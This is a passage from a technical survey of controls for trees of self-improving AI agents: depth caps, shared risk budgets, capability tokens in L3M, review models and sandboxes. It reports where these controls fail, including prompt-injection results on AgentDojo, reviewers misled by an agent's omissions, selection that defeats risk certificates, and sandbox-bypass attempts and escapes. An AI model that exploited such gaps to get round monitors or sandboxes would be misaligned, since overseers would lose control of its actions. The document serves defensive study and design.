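In theory, capping the depth of child agents can greatly reduce the range of problems a system can solve. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study a model that can call itself to solve part of a problem. Each call starts with a fresh context (the text the model can read at one time) and returns only its answer. They prove that with a context of size *S*, such a model can solve any problem that takes up to exponentially many steps in *S*. A model without calls would need an exponentially longer context. One layer of calls is only as powerful as summarizing old text to make room, so the extra power requires deep recursion.

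The depth required can be exponential, so a fixed cap of fifty would lose this theoretical advantage just as a cap of three does. The proof also sets no limit on running time and uses an idealized model that makes no mistakes. It does not show how many everyday tasks need deep delegation. Systems with a low cap can still bring practical gains. On questions about long documents, Lumer and Paul raised GPT-5's score from 71.75% with a single coding agent to 81.36% with a system limited to three layers.

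*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on self-made skills. Its agent follows a meta-skill, a skill for improving other skills, and uses the same procedure to improve the meta-skill itself. The resulting skills were tested on 83 SkillsBench tasks with the model GPT-6 Luna. It passed 45.5% of trials without skills, 56.4% with human-written skills, 55.9% with skills improved using the original meta-skill, and 60.7% with skills improved using the revised one. Revising the meta-skill therefore raised the pass rate by 4.8 points. The benefit varied by field, with a rise of 24 points on the five mathematics tasks but small falls in cybersecurity, natural science and industrial work.

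Most of the progress seems to have come early. The first revision raised the meta-skill's score on practice tasks from 0.55 to 0.83. The second tied with the first, though the agent kept it, and two further attempts did not replace it. A cap of one revision might have reduced performance only slightly, but the 60.7% result comes from the second revision, so the first one's share of the gain is unknown.

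Tao and colleagues limit derivation depth only indirectly, by allowing four candidates for each skill. The revised meta-skill is already two steps from human work, so if each candidate builds on the previous one, the fourth has a derivation depth of six. If someone raises the candidate budget, the search continues from the selected skill, and depth can keep increasing.

On a subset of tasks, increasing the budget from one candidate to eight raised the pass rate from 47.5% to 82.5%. However, the default budget had already worked well on these tasks. More candidates can also mean more alternatives tried side by side, so the result does not show that longer chains are better.

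The clearest evidence on version depth comes from experiments with a simulated robot arm. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) let an agent rewrite the rules and facts that its model reads, but not the model itself. They accepted a rewrite only if it passed at least three more validation trials than the current text and was no less safe. In 99 trials on kinds of task not used during the improvement, the agent passed 42 with the original text and between 60 and 84 with the texts from five successful runs.

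Most of this gain came with the first or second accepted rewrite, so a cap of two would have preserved most of it. For comparison, Yang and Xu ran a version that kept every rewrite without testing it. It improved for two generations and then declined, ending at 24 passes after four generations. A cap of two would have helped that version, although an activation gate could also have prevented the decline.

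The early plateau may be partly due to the test. The agent could make only 14 requests to its model per task, and it mainly learned to fit more robot commands into each request. After that, it had little left to gain. Other systems have kept improving for longer. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites, each better than the last, and a cap of two would have excluded the last five.

There is less evidence about whether systems can improve the way they improve themselves. Yang and Xu also let the system revise the instructions it followed when rewriting its rules. All three runs with the revised instructions produced a better text, but only one of three did with the original instructions. With so few runs, this difference could easily be due to chance.

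A company could reasonably start with a cap of two on both derivation and version depth, and let an engineer's review reset the count to zero. The cap would then limit how far the agent can go before a person checks its work. The company could set a higher cap where the agent is still making measurable progress.

Even a cap of one allows the first step, which may already be harmful. In the robot trials on unfamiliar tasks, the arm or gripper touched the table seven times, always under an improved text. Two of these contacts occurred under a text with only one accepted rewrite. The improved agents also completed more grasps and placements, which gave them more chances to hit the table. Each time, the back of one finger made contact. It sits 12 millimetres below the point that the robot's tools report, and the agent could not see how close it was. Yang and Xu conclude that the software that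 moves the arm should enforce a safe distance, whatever the agent's rules contain.

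## Budgets for authority in a growing tree of agents

A depth cap limits the number of agents, but 156 agents that can only read code and run tests may be safer than one that can change the live service. Starting a child agent uses computation, while letting it do something irreversible, such as deploying code or sending a payment, adds risk. Progressive risk vesting, a scheme from September 2026, sets a separate budget for each. Agents can start as many children as the computing budget allows, provided the children work in sandboxes. The whole tree shares one risk budget, and every irreversible action uses up part of it.

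The company first decides which harm the risk budget covers, such as the loss of customer data, and which actions could cause it. A coding agent can then edit and test an isolated copy of the service without using the budget, but it must draw on the budget to read passwords or deploy. Similarly, a bank's agent would draw on the budget to send a transfer but not to draft one. Sandboxed work is exempt only if the sandbox blocks every route to the harm. It still needs a spending cap, and *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets.

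### From request to action

Suppose the company accepts a 2% chance that one repair job loses customer data. The repair agent has started three children, and one of them asks to deploy its work to the live server. A program called the governor, which no agent can change, handles the request in five steps:

1. It records which agent is asking, that agent's lineage, and the exact command and server. The child cannot swap in a different release later.
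2. It applies fixed rules, such as a ban on deploying to the payment server. If the request breaks one, the governor refuses it or asks a person to narrow it, however small the risk may be.
3. It obtains a risk certificate, which is an upper limit on the probability that this action causes the harm, given everything that has happened so far. The child cannot write its own certificate. Here the limit is 0.5%.
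4. It checks that the budget still holds 0.5% and deducts it. Both happen in one indivisible operation, so two children cannot spend the same allowance.
5. It authorizes the command once. A second attempt needs a new certificate and a new charge.

A person's approval creates a new request, which goes through the same steps. If the company wants to give the child agent access for an hour instead of one command, the certificate has to cover everything the child could do in that hour and all the later effects.

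The governor does not return the 0.5% to the budget, even when the deployment goes well. If it did, the agent could keep taking the same small risk indefinitely, and after 200 independent deployments the chance of at least one loss would be 63%. Without returns, the budget allows four deployments at this level of risk, however many agents the tree has.

A parent agent can hand parts of its balance to its children, but the parts cannot add up to more than the parent had. Copying an agent must not copy its budget. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) illustrates this mistake with an agent that may spend 100 units and has two successors that each inherit the full 100.

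Agents need a shared budget because actions that each pass a separate check can together exceed the total limit. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated fifty purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, for a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a supplier's price alert prompted them all to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the combined exposure averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. With a thousand agents, it reached 48 times the limit. A shared budget kept exposure at about half the limit for every number of agents simulated, but it allowed only 14% of the purchases in the rush, and later orders had to wait until the budget was refilled.

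### Why the charges limit total harm

Let *H*ᵢ be the event that the *i*-th authorized action causes the harm, and *a*ᵢ the charge for it. Let *F*ᵢ₋₁ stand for everything known just before the governor authorizes that action, including how the agents came to request it. The theorem has two conditions:

P(*H*ᵢ | *F*ᵢ₋₁) ≤ *a*ᵢ for every authorized action, and *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … ≤ *δ* in every possible run.

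If both hold, the probability that any action in the run causes the harm is at most *δ*. The proof fits on one line:

P(*H*₁ or *H*₂ or …) ≤ Σ P(*H*ᵢ) = Σ E[P(*H*ᵢ | *F*ᵢ₋₁)] ≤ E[Σ *a*ᵢ] ≤ *δ*.

The first step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The second step rewrites each chance as an average over all the histories that could have come before it. The last two steps use the two conditions. The result holds for the first *n* actions for every *n*, so it also holds for a run that never ends.

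The proof holds even if the agents' failures depend on one another and the agents choose each action based on earlier results, so the tree can take any shape. However, the proof assumes that every certificate is correct and gives no method for producing correct certificates.

The limit also applies to a single run, so a company that starts a thousand repair jobs, each with a budget of 2%, should be prepared for harm in up to twenty of them.

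### Selection can double the risk

A certificate can be correct about the average candidate deployment but wrong about the requests that reach the governor. Suppose half of all candidates carry no risk and the other half carry a risk of 2*r*. A careful study of all the candidates would correctly find an average risk of *r*. But if the parent forwards only candidates from the risky half, every request carries twice the risk stated on its certificate.

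This can happen without any agent cheating. Deployments that skip the database backup finish sooner, so a parent that forwards the fastest candidate will tend to pick them. With *r* at 0.5%, four deployments would use up the 2% budget while carrying a true risk of almost 4%. The certificate therefore has to state the risk of this request given that the parent chose it and the information the parent used to choose.

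Most statistical guarantees for agents hold on average. *CORA* (2026), a method for agents that operate phones, limits the average rate of harmful actions among the actions it encounters. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) warn in *CASEL* that such a limit covers a whole set of actions but not a smaller set picked from it, which may contain most of the harmful ones.

An average can also understate the danger within a single request. A payment request contains an account number, an amount and perhaps a message, and an attacker gains far more by changing the account number than the other fields. In the benchmark data used in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), only about 12% of the fields determined where an action was directed. If attackers were limited to controlling 1% of all fields on average, they could still control roughly 8% of those.

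### Paying at creation or at authorization

A stricter accounting rule would charge for every child agent when its parent starts it, because any of them might later act. Charging at authorization can never do worse, as long as the charges and the computing limits stay the same. The agents that act are a subset of the agents that exist, so any plan that fits the company's budget under the stricter rule also fits when agents are charged at authorization.

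A simulation of 200,000 episodes compared charging a parent's risk budget when it creates candidates with charging it when it authorizes one. In each episode, the parent creates candidates, scores them with some error, and authorizes the one with the highest score. The risk budget is 0.05, each charge is 0.01, and each candidate uses a little computation. Charging at creation limits the parent to five candidates. Charging at authorization uses only 0.01 of the budget, however many candidates there are. Average net utility, the quality of the chosen candidate minus a penalty for computation, was highest with 14 candidates, at 0.737, compared with 0.697 for five.

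The gain of nearly 6% depends on how the simulation was set up. The simulation never refunded the charge for creating a candidate, even if the parent discarded it at once, and a refund would close much of the gap. It also fixed the risk of the chosen candidate at 0.01, however widely the parent searched. In practice, a wider search can make a dangerous choice more likely. If one candidate in twenty takes a dangerous shortcut that earns it the top score, a parent with five candidates will choose a dangerous one 23% of the time, and a parent with 14 will do so 51% of the time. A valid certificate would have to rise with the number of candidates, which would remove some of the advantage.

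The budget may still be too small to cover every worthwhile request. If the company can estimate the average value and risk of each kind of action, it can calculate a minimum benefit per unit of risk and authorize only actions that exceed it. It would then probably deploy a repaired booking page but not a spelling correction that carries the same risk.

### When authority spreads

Without a shared budget, total risk depends on how quickly authority spreads down the tree. Suppose each authorized agent starts an average of *m* candidates, and a share *s* of them later receive authority of their own. The authority reproduction number is

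*R* = *m* × *s*,

the average number of newly authorized agents that each authorized agent produces. With three candidates per agent and one in five authorized, *R* is 0.6. As with the reproduction number of an infectious disease, the behaviour changes at one.

In the simplest model, every authorized agent has the same probability *p* of causing harm, independently of the others, and the number of authorized children varies randomly around *R* (following a Poisson distribution). Let *h* be the probability that the whole tree causes no harm. For that to happen, the first agent must do no harm, and neither must the tree below any of its authorized children, so

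*h* = (1 − *p*) × exp(*R*(*h* − 1)).

If the equation has more than one solution, the largest is the right one. The table gives the total probability of harm, 1 − *h*, for two levels of local risk.

| Authority reproduction number | Total harm when *p* = 0.005 | Total harm when *p* = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1 | 9.68% | 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

If each agent authorizes an average of 0.6 others, the tree dies out after an average of 2.5 authorized agents, and the total risk is about 2.5 times the local risk *p*. Halving the local risk therefore halves the total. If the average is one, the tree eventually dies out but can grow very large first, and the total risk falls only with the square root of *p*. The company would then have to cut the local risk to a quarter to halve the total.

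When *R* is 1.4, the tree has a 51.10% chance of never dying out. A tree that grows forever contains infinitely many authorized agents, so one of them will eventually cause harm, however small *p* is. Making every action 500 times safer lowers the total probability of harm by less than one percentage point. Authorizing fewer agents works far better. With three candidates per agent, reducing the share authorized from 47% to 20% lowers *R* from 1.4 to 0.6.

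No real tree is infinite, and a depth cap removes this floor. With at most *d* layers below the first agent, the total risk is no greater than

*p* × (1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *R*ᵈ),

which shrinks to zero along with *p*. For *R* = 1.4, ten layers and a local risk of 0.00001, the limit is about 0.1% instead of 51%.

However, the company cannot tell its risk from the cap alone. At a local risk of 0.005 and *R* = 1.4, the same model gives a 3.4% chance of harm with three layers, 7.5% with five and 27.7% with ten. If every agent instead starts five children and all of them receive authority, three layers are enough for 156 authorized agents and a 54% chance of harm. A risk budget of 2% limits the chance of harm to 2% in both trees if the certificates are valid.

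These figures come from equations and random draws, without running any language model, so the percentages are not estimates for any deployed system. The reproduction number is still useful as a warning sign, because a company can count how many authorized agents each authorized agent produces.

### The missing certificates

Nobody has shown how to obtain the kind of certificate the theorem needs. Even certifying an average, which is easier, takes a lot of data. With the method of Rahman and colleagues, *n* examples can support a limit no lower than 1/(*n* + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 examples. Being 95% confident in that limit takes about 300 examples with no failures. At the same confidence, a limit of 0.01% would take about 30,000. The actions that matter most are often rare. Across six models, the researchers found only about 91 fields containing passwords or other credentials,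 enough for a limit of about 3%.

Such a limit may also stop holding when conditions change. The researchers took a safety threshold that someone might have set using attacks that copy the attacker's text word for word, and tested it on attacks that do not. Violations averaged 4.8% against a limit of 2%, and reached 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on the new attacks brought violations below 0.1%, but the system then interfered with 84% of harmless fields. Similarly, a certificate for last month's deployments may not cover a script the agent wrote today.

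Zhang and colleagues show that a system can exceed its budget when it uses ordinary risk estimates instead of certificates. They proved a theorem nearly identical to the one above, for expected harm instead of the probability of harm, then tested a budget based on it in a simulation. The controller could check an action first or run it directly, which deducted the best available estimate of the action's risk from the budget. On 54% of the actions that ran directly, the true risk was higher than the estimate, and the harm from these actions exceeded a budget of 0.04 by 10%.

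The budget made things worse overall. With the same amount of computation, 11.8% of runs with the budget had a serious harmful side effect, compared with 7.0% of runs without it. Once a run had used up its budget, the controller sent even low-risk actions for checks that used a lot of computation, which left less for checking dangerous actions elsewhere. The comparison with progressive risk vesting is not exact, because vesting would refuse those late actions or require narrower ones. But vesting would also let early requests use up the budget, even if later ones were more valuable.

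*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) certifies whole runs, so it does not need to certify each action given its history, and the actions within a run can depend on one another. It assumes that future runs will resemble the past runs used for calibration, which self-improvement again puts in doubt.

Products already check individual actions before they run. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model judges each potentially harmful action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it also checks the task when an agent hands work to a child, and the child's actions when the work comes back. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands in tests, while 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6%. Auto mode returns control to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. It keeps no running total of the risk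 from the actions it approves, so an agent can take hundreds of slightly risky actions without reaching any limit.

Turning this check into a source of certificates would not be easy. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. To convert that rate into a charge, a company would also need to know what fraction of requests are dangerous. If it were one in a thousand, the average charge would be 0.017%, and a 2% budget would last for about 120 requests. But with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. And an average over all requests would still be vulnerable to selection.

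*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a scheme modelled on insurance, which sets a price for each action before it runs and deducts that price from a reserve. If the reserve is too low, the system substitutes a safer action, such as recording a proposed deletion without carrying it out. Three live models proposed changes to a real database under this scheme, and none caused a loss at low budgets. This is weak evidence that the prices were right, because a low budget blocks most risky actions whatever the prices are. The models also differed in how many further actions they proposed after a refusal, which suggests that a company would need to set prices separately for each model.

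### Agents that fail together

The branching model assumes that agents fail independently, but child agents often run on the same model and call the same skills. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten agents on one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent ones. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a Claude model judging the same teammate were all wrong at once 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Mixing models only partly helped, because some cases are hard for all of them.

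Shared faults can make harm much larger without making it more likely. Suppose 156 agents all deploy with the same helper, which has a 0.5% chance of containing a fault that destroys data. If that fault is the only danger, the chance of any harm is 0.5%, compared with 54% for independent failures. But if the fault is there, all 156 deployments destroy data. The theorem limits only the chance that any harm occurs, so a company that also wants to limit the size of the loss needs a second budget for it.

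The theorem still holds when failures are linked, but the certificates become harder to write. Once one deployment has destroyed data, the risk of the next deployment with the same helper rises from 0.5% to nearly 100%, and its certificate must include the higher figure. The governor therefore needs a report of the failure and a record of which other requests depend on the helper.

The pricing system would also have to react quickly. In one version of Mohammadi's simulation, the event that made all the agents buy at once also made their losses harder to recover. When prices didn't reflect this link, the company exceeded its limit in 59% of runs while its accounts still showed it within budget. Raising prices as soon as the rush began solved the problem. When the system took five time steps to detect a fifty-step rush, the company still exceeded its limit in 39% of runs, and a ten-step delay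 was as bad as not detecting the rush at all.

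## Sandboxed tools and child agents

Sandboxed work does not count against a risk budget, so the budget depends on the sandbox to prevent harm. This confinement takes two forms, and a system can have either without the other. Isolation keeps code in the sandbox from reaching certain files, programs or network addresses. Attenuation limits delegation, so that an agent can give a child no more authority than it holds itself.

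### Isolation and attenuation

The operating system usually enforces isolation. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a test framework that routes a coding agent's network traffic through a proxy the agent can't reconfigure, makes files outside a small workspace read-only, and runs the agent without administrator rights. These limits apply to every process in the environment, and an agent that hits one sees only an ordinary error.

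The design in *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) is stricter, because the agent cannot directly read even its own workspace. Its process can load system libraries, read its own cryptographic key and connect to one outside program, the broker. It cannot use the network or start other programs. The broker handles every file operation and every request to the model, so it can check and record them all. Direct access would be faster, but the company would have no record of an agent opening a password file.

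Attenuation is a rule about sets. If *A* stands for an agent's authority, then

*A*(child) ⊆ *A*(parent).

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) states this rule for skills that call other skills. If it holds at every step, the last skill in a chain has no more authority than the first, though the first may already have too much.

Suppose the repair agent may edit code and run tests, but may not deploy to the live server. It starts a child with the same two permissions, so attenuation holds. But isolation fails, because the tests run on a machine where an engineer has left the live server's password in a file, and any test the child writes can read that file.

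*Metis* (2026), which describes a harness for software agents, shows how this gap can arise. Metis gives a child agent only tools that its parent has and its own settings allow. It can also give the child a separate working copy of the code, which keeps the child's edits apart from the parent's but does not separate their network access, credentials or machine resources.

Suppose the company puts the child in a sandbox that blocks everything except the project's files and the deployment service. The sandbox works perfectly, but the harness signs every child in to the deployment service with the company's standard account, which can change the live server. The parent could not do that, so attenuation has failed even though the child never escaped the sandbox.

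Real permission settings can be hard to compare. *AuthorityLens* (2026) reports an audit of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Children of its build agent cannot start other agents, but they can edit files. One class of agent can read .env files, which often hold passwords, without asking a person, while both kinds of top-level agent have to ask. If a top-level agent can start a child of this class, it can use the child to get the contents of those files without asking.

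### From a grant to a system call

Amazon's L3M, a harness for agents that write their own tools, combines attenuation with some isolation. Eisenach, George and colleagues (*L3M*, 2026) built it in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A person writes a grant for the first agent, which records what the agent may do, including which code branches it may change, which web hosts it may contact and whether it may start child agents. The agent cannot edit its own grant.

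Suppose the repair agent starts a child to fix the booking page, with access to one working copy of the code and no network. The grant takes effect in four steps:

1. When the child starts, the harness reads its grant and creates a capability token for each kind of authority in it. The file token lists the directories the child may use. There is no network token.
2. Every tool has a footprint, a list of the kinds of effect its code can have. The harness offers the model only the tools whose footprints the tokens cover, so the child gets a file editor but no web fetcher.
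3. The model asks to edit a file. The editing tool passes the request and the file token to a provider, the part of the harness that deals with the operating system.
4. The provider checks the file's location against the token. If the location is allowed, the provider makes the system call, which is the request to the operating system that changes the file.

Withholding a tool works better than telling the model not to use it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites tests of software that filters an agent's list of tools. When only the prompt restricted the agents, the rate of unauthorized calls was 48.5% to 68.5%. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt reduced the rate to 4% to 37%, and removing the forbidden tools reduced it to zero.

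The tokens would be useless if an agent could write code that made new ones. In L3M, only the module that defines a type of token can create tokens of that type. A separate program inspects every build and rejects code that creates tokens anywhere else, or that writes files or starts processes without going through a provider. It inspects the code after the compiler has resolved names, so giving a forbidden function a new name does not hide it.

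### What a child receives

A parent that wants a child requests a grant for it. L3M can narrow one grant by another, item by item:

*G*(child) = *G*(parent) ⊓ *G*(role).

The operator ⊓ keeps only what both grants allow. If the parent may contact hosts A and B, and the role allows B and C, the child may contact only B. Eisenach and colleagues proved that the result never exceeds the parent's grant.

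When a parent starts a child, however, the harness checks the request against the parent's current grant and refuses it if it goes beyond that grant, rather than quietly trimming it. If the repair agent may deploy only to the test server and asks for a child that can deploy to the live one, it gets no child. Refusing exposes the mistake at once, whereas a child with a trimmed grant might discover halfway through its task that it cannot finish.

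A child can still end up with more authority than its parent. Another ancestor, such as a grandparent, can later issue the child a new grant, which the harness checks against that ancestor's authority. The theorem for the whole tree therefore compares every descendant with the first agent. It must also allow for the code branches and mailboxes of the agents in between, because a child can receive access to its parent's own branches, which the parent's stored grant does not list. Without this allowance, the theorem is false after a single layer. The theorem does not cover trees in which a person has later issued a new grant.

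L3M has a separate budget for computation, which it counts in model calls. As with a risk budget, a parent cannot give its children more than it has. With 100 calls, it could lend 30 to each of three children and keep 10, but it could not then lend 20 to a fourth. If the parent starts with a limit of *p*, lends *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, and has *p*′ left, then

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *p*′ ≤ *p*.

When a child retires, its loan returns to the parent. The proof covers only one batch of loans, so it does not establish a limit for a run with many loans and returns.

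The grant also specifies whether an agent can start child agents. It may allow none, or only temporary children, which the harness retires as soon as the call that started them returns. The highest level allows children that persist after that call returns.

### Turning a script into a tool

Suppose the repair agent often reads hundreds of log files to find out which errors are most common. Going through them one at a time takes many model calls. In L3M, the agent can write a program that reads all the logs and returns a count, and save it in its own folder. The next time the agent starts, the harness checks the program and offers it as a tool. Eisenach and colleagues call this a sealed program. It has to pass three checks:

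- **The seal.** The file must contain a single expression in a restricted form. The harness checks the form before the compiler fully processes the file, because processing Lean source can itself run code. It also rejects unsafe operations, attempts to create tokens and any extra unproved assumptions.
- **The type.** In programming, a type describes what kind of thing a piece of code is, such as a number or a function that turns text into a number. The type of a sealed program includes its footprint. The log counter declares that it reads files and does nothing else. If its code also tries to fetch a web page, the types do not match and the harness rejects the program.
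- **The surface.** The harness checks that sealed programs may have the declared effects at all, and offers the tool only if the agent's tokens cover them.

The type therefore works as a permission request, so an engineer can see what the program may do without reading the rest of its code. When the program runs, it receives tokens that the agent already had, so the agent gains a capability but no additional authority.

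Sealed programs cannot call the model, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or build software. They can start child agents, subject to the usual checks. The deployment helper runs a dozen shell commands, so it would need a complete redesign to become a sealed program. The ban on shell commands is a serious restriction for coding agents, which often use scripts to run other software.

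*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar system that checks tools later, while they are running. Its agents write tools in TypeScript, and every request from a tool goes through one entry point, where the harness checks the agent's permissions. In tests, the system blocked all 119 unauthorized effects and refused none of the 119 permitted ones. Zhang does not claim that the system isolates code as strongly as an operating system can, so it is mainly a form of attenuation.

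*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further than L3M by checking the code for every action, including code that the agent will use only once. The model writes each action in Scala, and the compiler checks the whole action before any of it runs. In one example, code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 is followed by a type error. The compiler rejects the whole action, so the balance stays at 100.

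The code can use only the tools and data available at that point in the surrounding program. An optional Scala feature also lets the compiler stop the code from returning a function that retains temporary access. Without this check, a self-extending agent with access to customer files for one task could store a tool that kept the access afterwards.

LACUNA's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a collection of prompt-injection attacks. Seven of 949 attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of 949 with o4-mini. The compiler cannot prevent an attack that misuses a permission the task needs. The checks may also make agents less effective. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76% of a set of customer-service tasks with LACUNA and 90% with ordinary tool calls.

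### Which actions run without review

People tend to approve permission requests almost automatically. Eisenach and colleagues cite a finding that Claude Code's users approve about 93% of them. L3M therefore skips review when the harness can undo an action or when a token has limited the action's reach in advance. The table shows how this works under the default settings.

| Action | Can the harness undo it? | Does a token limit its reach? | Review? |
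|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the agent's own directories | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send code to a permitted repository | No | Yes | No |
| Fetch a page from a permitted website | No | Yes | No |
| Run a shell command in a sandbox with no network | No | No | Yes |
| Run a shell command outside the sandbox | No | No | Yes |

The harness determines this from a tool's footprint, so an agent cannot exempt its own program by labelling it safe. If the program has several kinds of effect, the harness uses the one that is hardest to undo, unless tokens limit all of them.

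A limited action can still do great harm. If the company automatically deploys all code that reaches its main repository, an agent with permission to send code there can change the live service without review. The harness cannot undo the change. A company that also used a risk budget would have to count the action against that budget, even though L3M would let the action run freely.

For other actions, a second model reviews the proposed call and the agent's reason for it, judges the call safe or unsafe, and may suggest another tool. The agent can then keep the call, switch to the suggested tool or withdraw. If it keeps a call judged unsafe, it has to defend the decision, by default in one more round. A person decides only if the two models still disagree. When nobody is present, the default is to reject the call.

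This review can miss important facts because the reviewer relies partly on the agent's own explanation. For example, the agent might leave out that a web address in its command came from a stranger's bug report.

### Splitting dangerous work between agents

Some actions are dangerous only in combination. An agent that can read private code and use the internet can leak the code. Eisenach and colleagues suggest giving the code to one agent and internet access to another, and letting them communicate only by message.

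Let *S* be the private code, *M* everything the private agent writes to the researcher, *E* everything the researcher sends out, and *Z* the public information. If the researcher can learn about the code only from the messages, then

*I*(*S*; *E* | *Z*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *M* | *Z*) ≤ *H*(*M* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits.

*I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, *H* measures how much information the messages can carry, and *k* is their total length in bytes. The first step holds because the researcher cannot pass on more about the code than it received. The last holds because each byte has eight bits. 100 bytes of messages can therefore leak at most 800 bits, however many web pages the researcher visits.

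That is far too little for the whole codebase, but enough for several passwords. The bound also requires a fixed message length, since varying the length could carry information. The timing and number of messages could carry information too, and L3M does not yet enforce a limit on any of the three.

A similar split can protect the repair agent from hidden instructions in bug reports. A sealed program gives the report to a temporary child that has no project files or network access. The child answers a question, such as whether the report concerns the payment page. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and replaces any other reply with "unclear". The child's answer may still be wrong, and hidden instructions can take over the child, but those instructions can affect the repair agent only through the choice among three words, which carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits.

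L3M also lets an agent edit the instructions for building the web service, but the harness runs them only after a person has approved that exact version. The harness stores a fingerprint of the approved text, so any later edit cancels the approval. The agent can instead use a restricted kind of build file, which needs no approval because the harness writes all the commands itself.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, takes a different approach. One agent can hold two permissions that are dangerous together, but the system keeps a history of the session and blocks forbidden combinations. For example, an agent that has read customer records can no longer send an email to an outside address. Each agent has a set of permitted resources *R*, action types *A* and data classes *D*, along with a set *X* of forbidden combinations. Delegation combines the parent's limits with those of the child's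 role:

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

The child keeps only the permissions that appear in both sets, but every prohibition from either set applies to it. The child therefore cannot remove a prohibition it inherits from its parent.

Muruaga tested the system by inserting the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one, so the test didn't rely on a model falling for an attack. On AgentDojo, the success rate of data theft attempts fell from between 75% and 100% to zero. A further check that each action fitted the declared task cut the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%. The completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

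The system blocks only the combinations someone has listed. Its security also depends on an attacker being unable to act across sessions, which is hard to assume for an agent that keeps its skills and memories between sessions.

### What the restrictions cost

Eisenach and colleagues measured how L3M's restrictions affected performance on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Claude Opus 5 attempted each task three times with each setup. The table shows the share of tasks it solved at least once, and the average number of model calls and tokens it used in successful attempts.

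| Setup | Tasks solved | Model calls | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code without permission checks | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 |
| L3M with a shell and no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 |
| L3M with a shell and review, unresolved disagreements approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 12.10 |
| L3M with a shell and review, unresolved disagreements rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 |
| L3M with only tools that need no review | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 |
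| The same, without sealed programs | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 |

Without a shell, L3M solved about two thirds as many tasks as it did with one. The total number of successful attempts fell more sharply, from 34 to 18. Claude Code did much better than either version, but the comparison favours it somewhat. The researchers chose tasks that Claude Code had already finished in reasonable time, its shell could use the internet, and they had not yet tuned L3M for efficiency.

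Sealed programs added 2.7 percentage points, or one task out of 37, which is too little to show whether they help. The agent used them in five of its 18 successful attempts, although its instructions did not particularly encourage their use.

Reviewing shell commands, which were about a quarter of all tool calls, nearly doubled the number of model calls but made no clear difference to the share of tasks solved. The reviewer eventually judged around 90% of the commands safe. The agent switched to an unreviewed tool in about 6% of cases and withdrew the command in another 2%. Only 2.4% ended in a disagreement that a person would have had to settle, so review would take up little of an engineer's time. The experiment did not test how many harmful commands the reviewer would catch.

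### What L3M proves and what it trusts

L3M's theorems concern individual checks. One proves that the text of a permitted file path cannot lead outside the agent's directories. Another proves that, under the default settings, a tool always goes to review if its effects are irreversible and no token limits them. No theorem covers a whole session, in which these checks must work together with the operating system and other software. Eisenach and colleagues support their claim about whole sessions with arguments and tests.

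L3M's proofs assume that the Lean compiler, the Linux operating system, Git (the program that stores L3M's code and records), the model provider's interface and the person who writes the first grant can all be trusted. The rule that agents cannot forge tokens depends on the program that inspects each build, and nobody has proved that this program catches every forgery.

Loading a sealed program is itself risky, because the harness has to process source code that an untrusted agent wrote, and no theorem shows that malicious source cannot affect the machine during loading. The proof about the seal covers only the functions and other definitions that a program names directly. This risk matters more for a self-extending agent, which may have new source to load every time it starts. A company could reduce the risk by first loading new programs on a separate machine that holds nothing valuable.

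L3M's threat model includes an attacker who takes over the model and chooses all its tool calls. The tokens limit the damage but do not prevent it. A hijacked child with permission to edit the booking page can still break it. If an agent can read a secret key and send files to a public repository, it can publish the key without exceeding its grant. An agent can also have a special grant to run commands outside the sandbox. The proofs of confinement do not apply to those commands, and only review can stop them.

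### Do sandboxes hold?

An early measurement of sandbox bypassing comes from STOP, a 2023 system that applied a code-improving program to itself. Zelikman and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 10,000 separate revisions of the program and found signs that code would run outside the sandbox in 0.42% of them, compared with 0.12% for GPT-3.5. With a written warning, the rates were 0.46% and 0.17%, although the increases could be due to chance. The reasons given in the code comments, such as efficiency, showed no malicious plan.

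Even a rate this low matters when an agent revises itself many times. If each revision independently had a 0.42% chance of attempting to leave the sandbox, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 50% after 165 revisions. But these were old models, and the search counted suspicious code, not successful escapes from a sandbox enforced by the operating system.

Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counts three major incidents in which agents in real systems escaped their sandboxes and took unauthorized actions.

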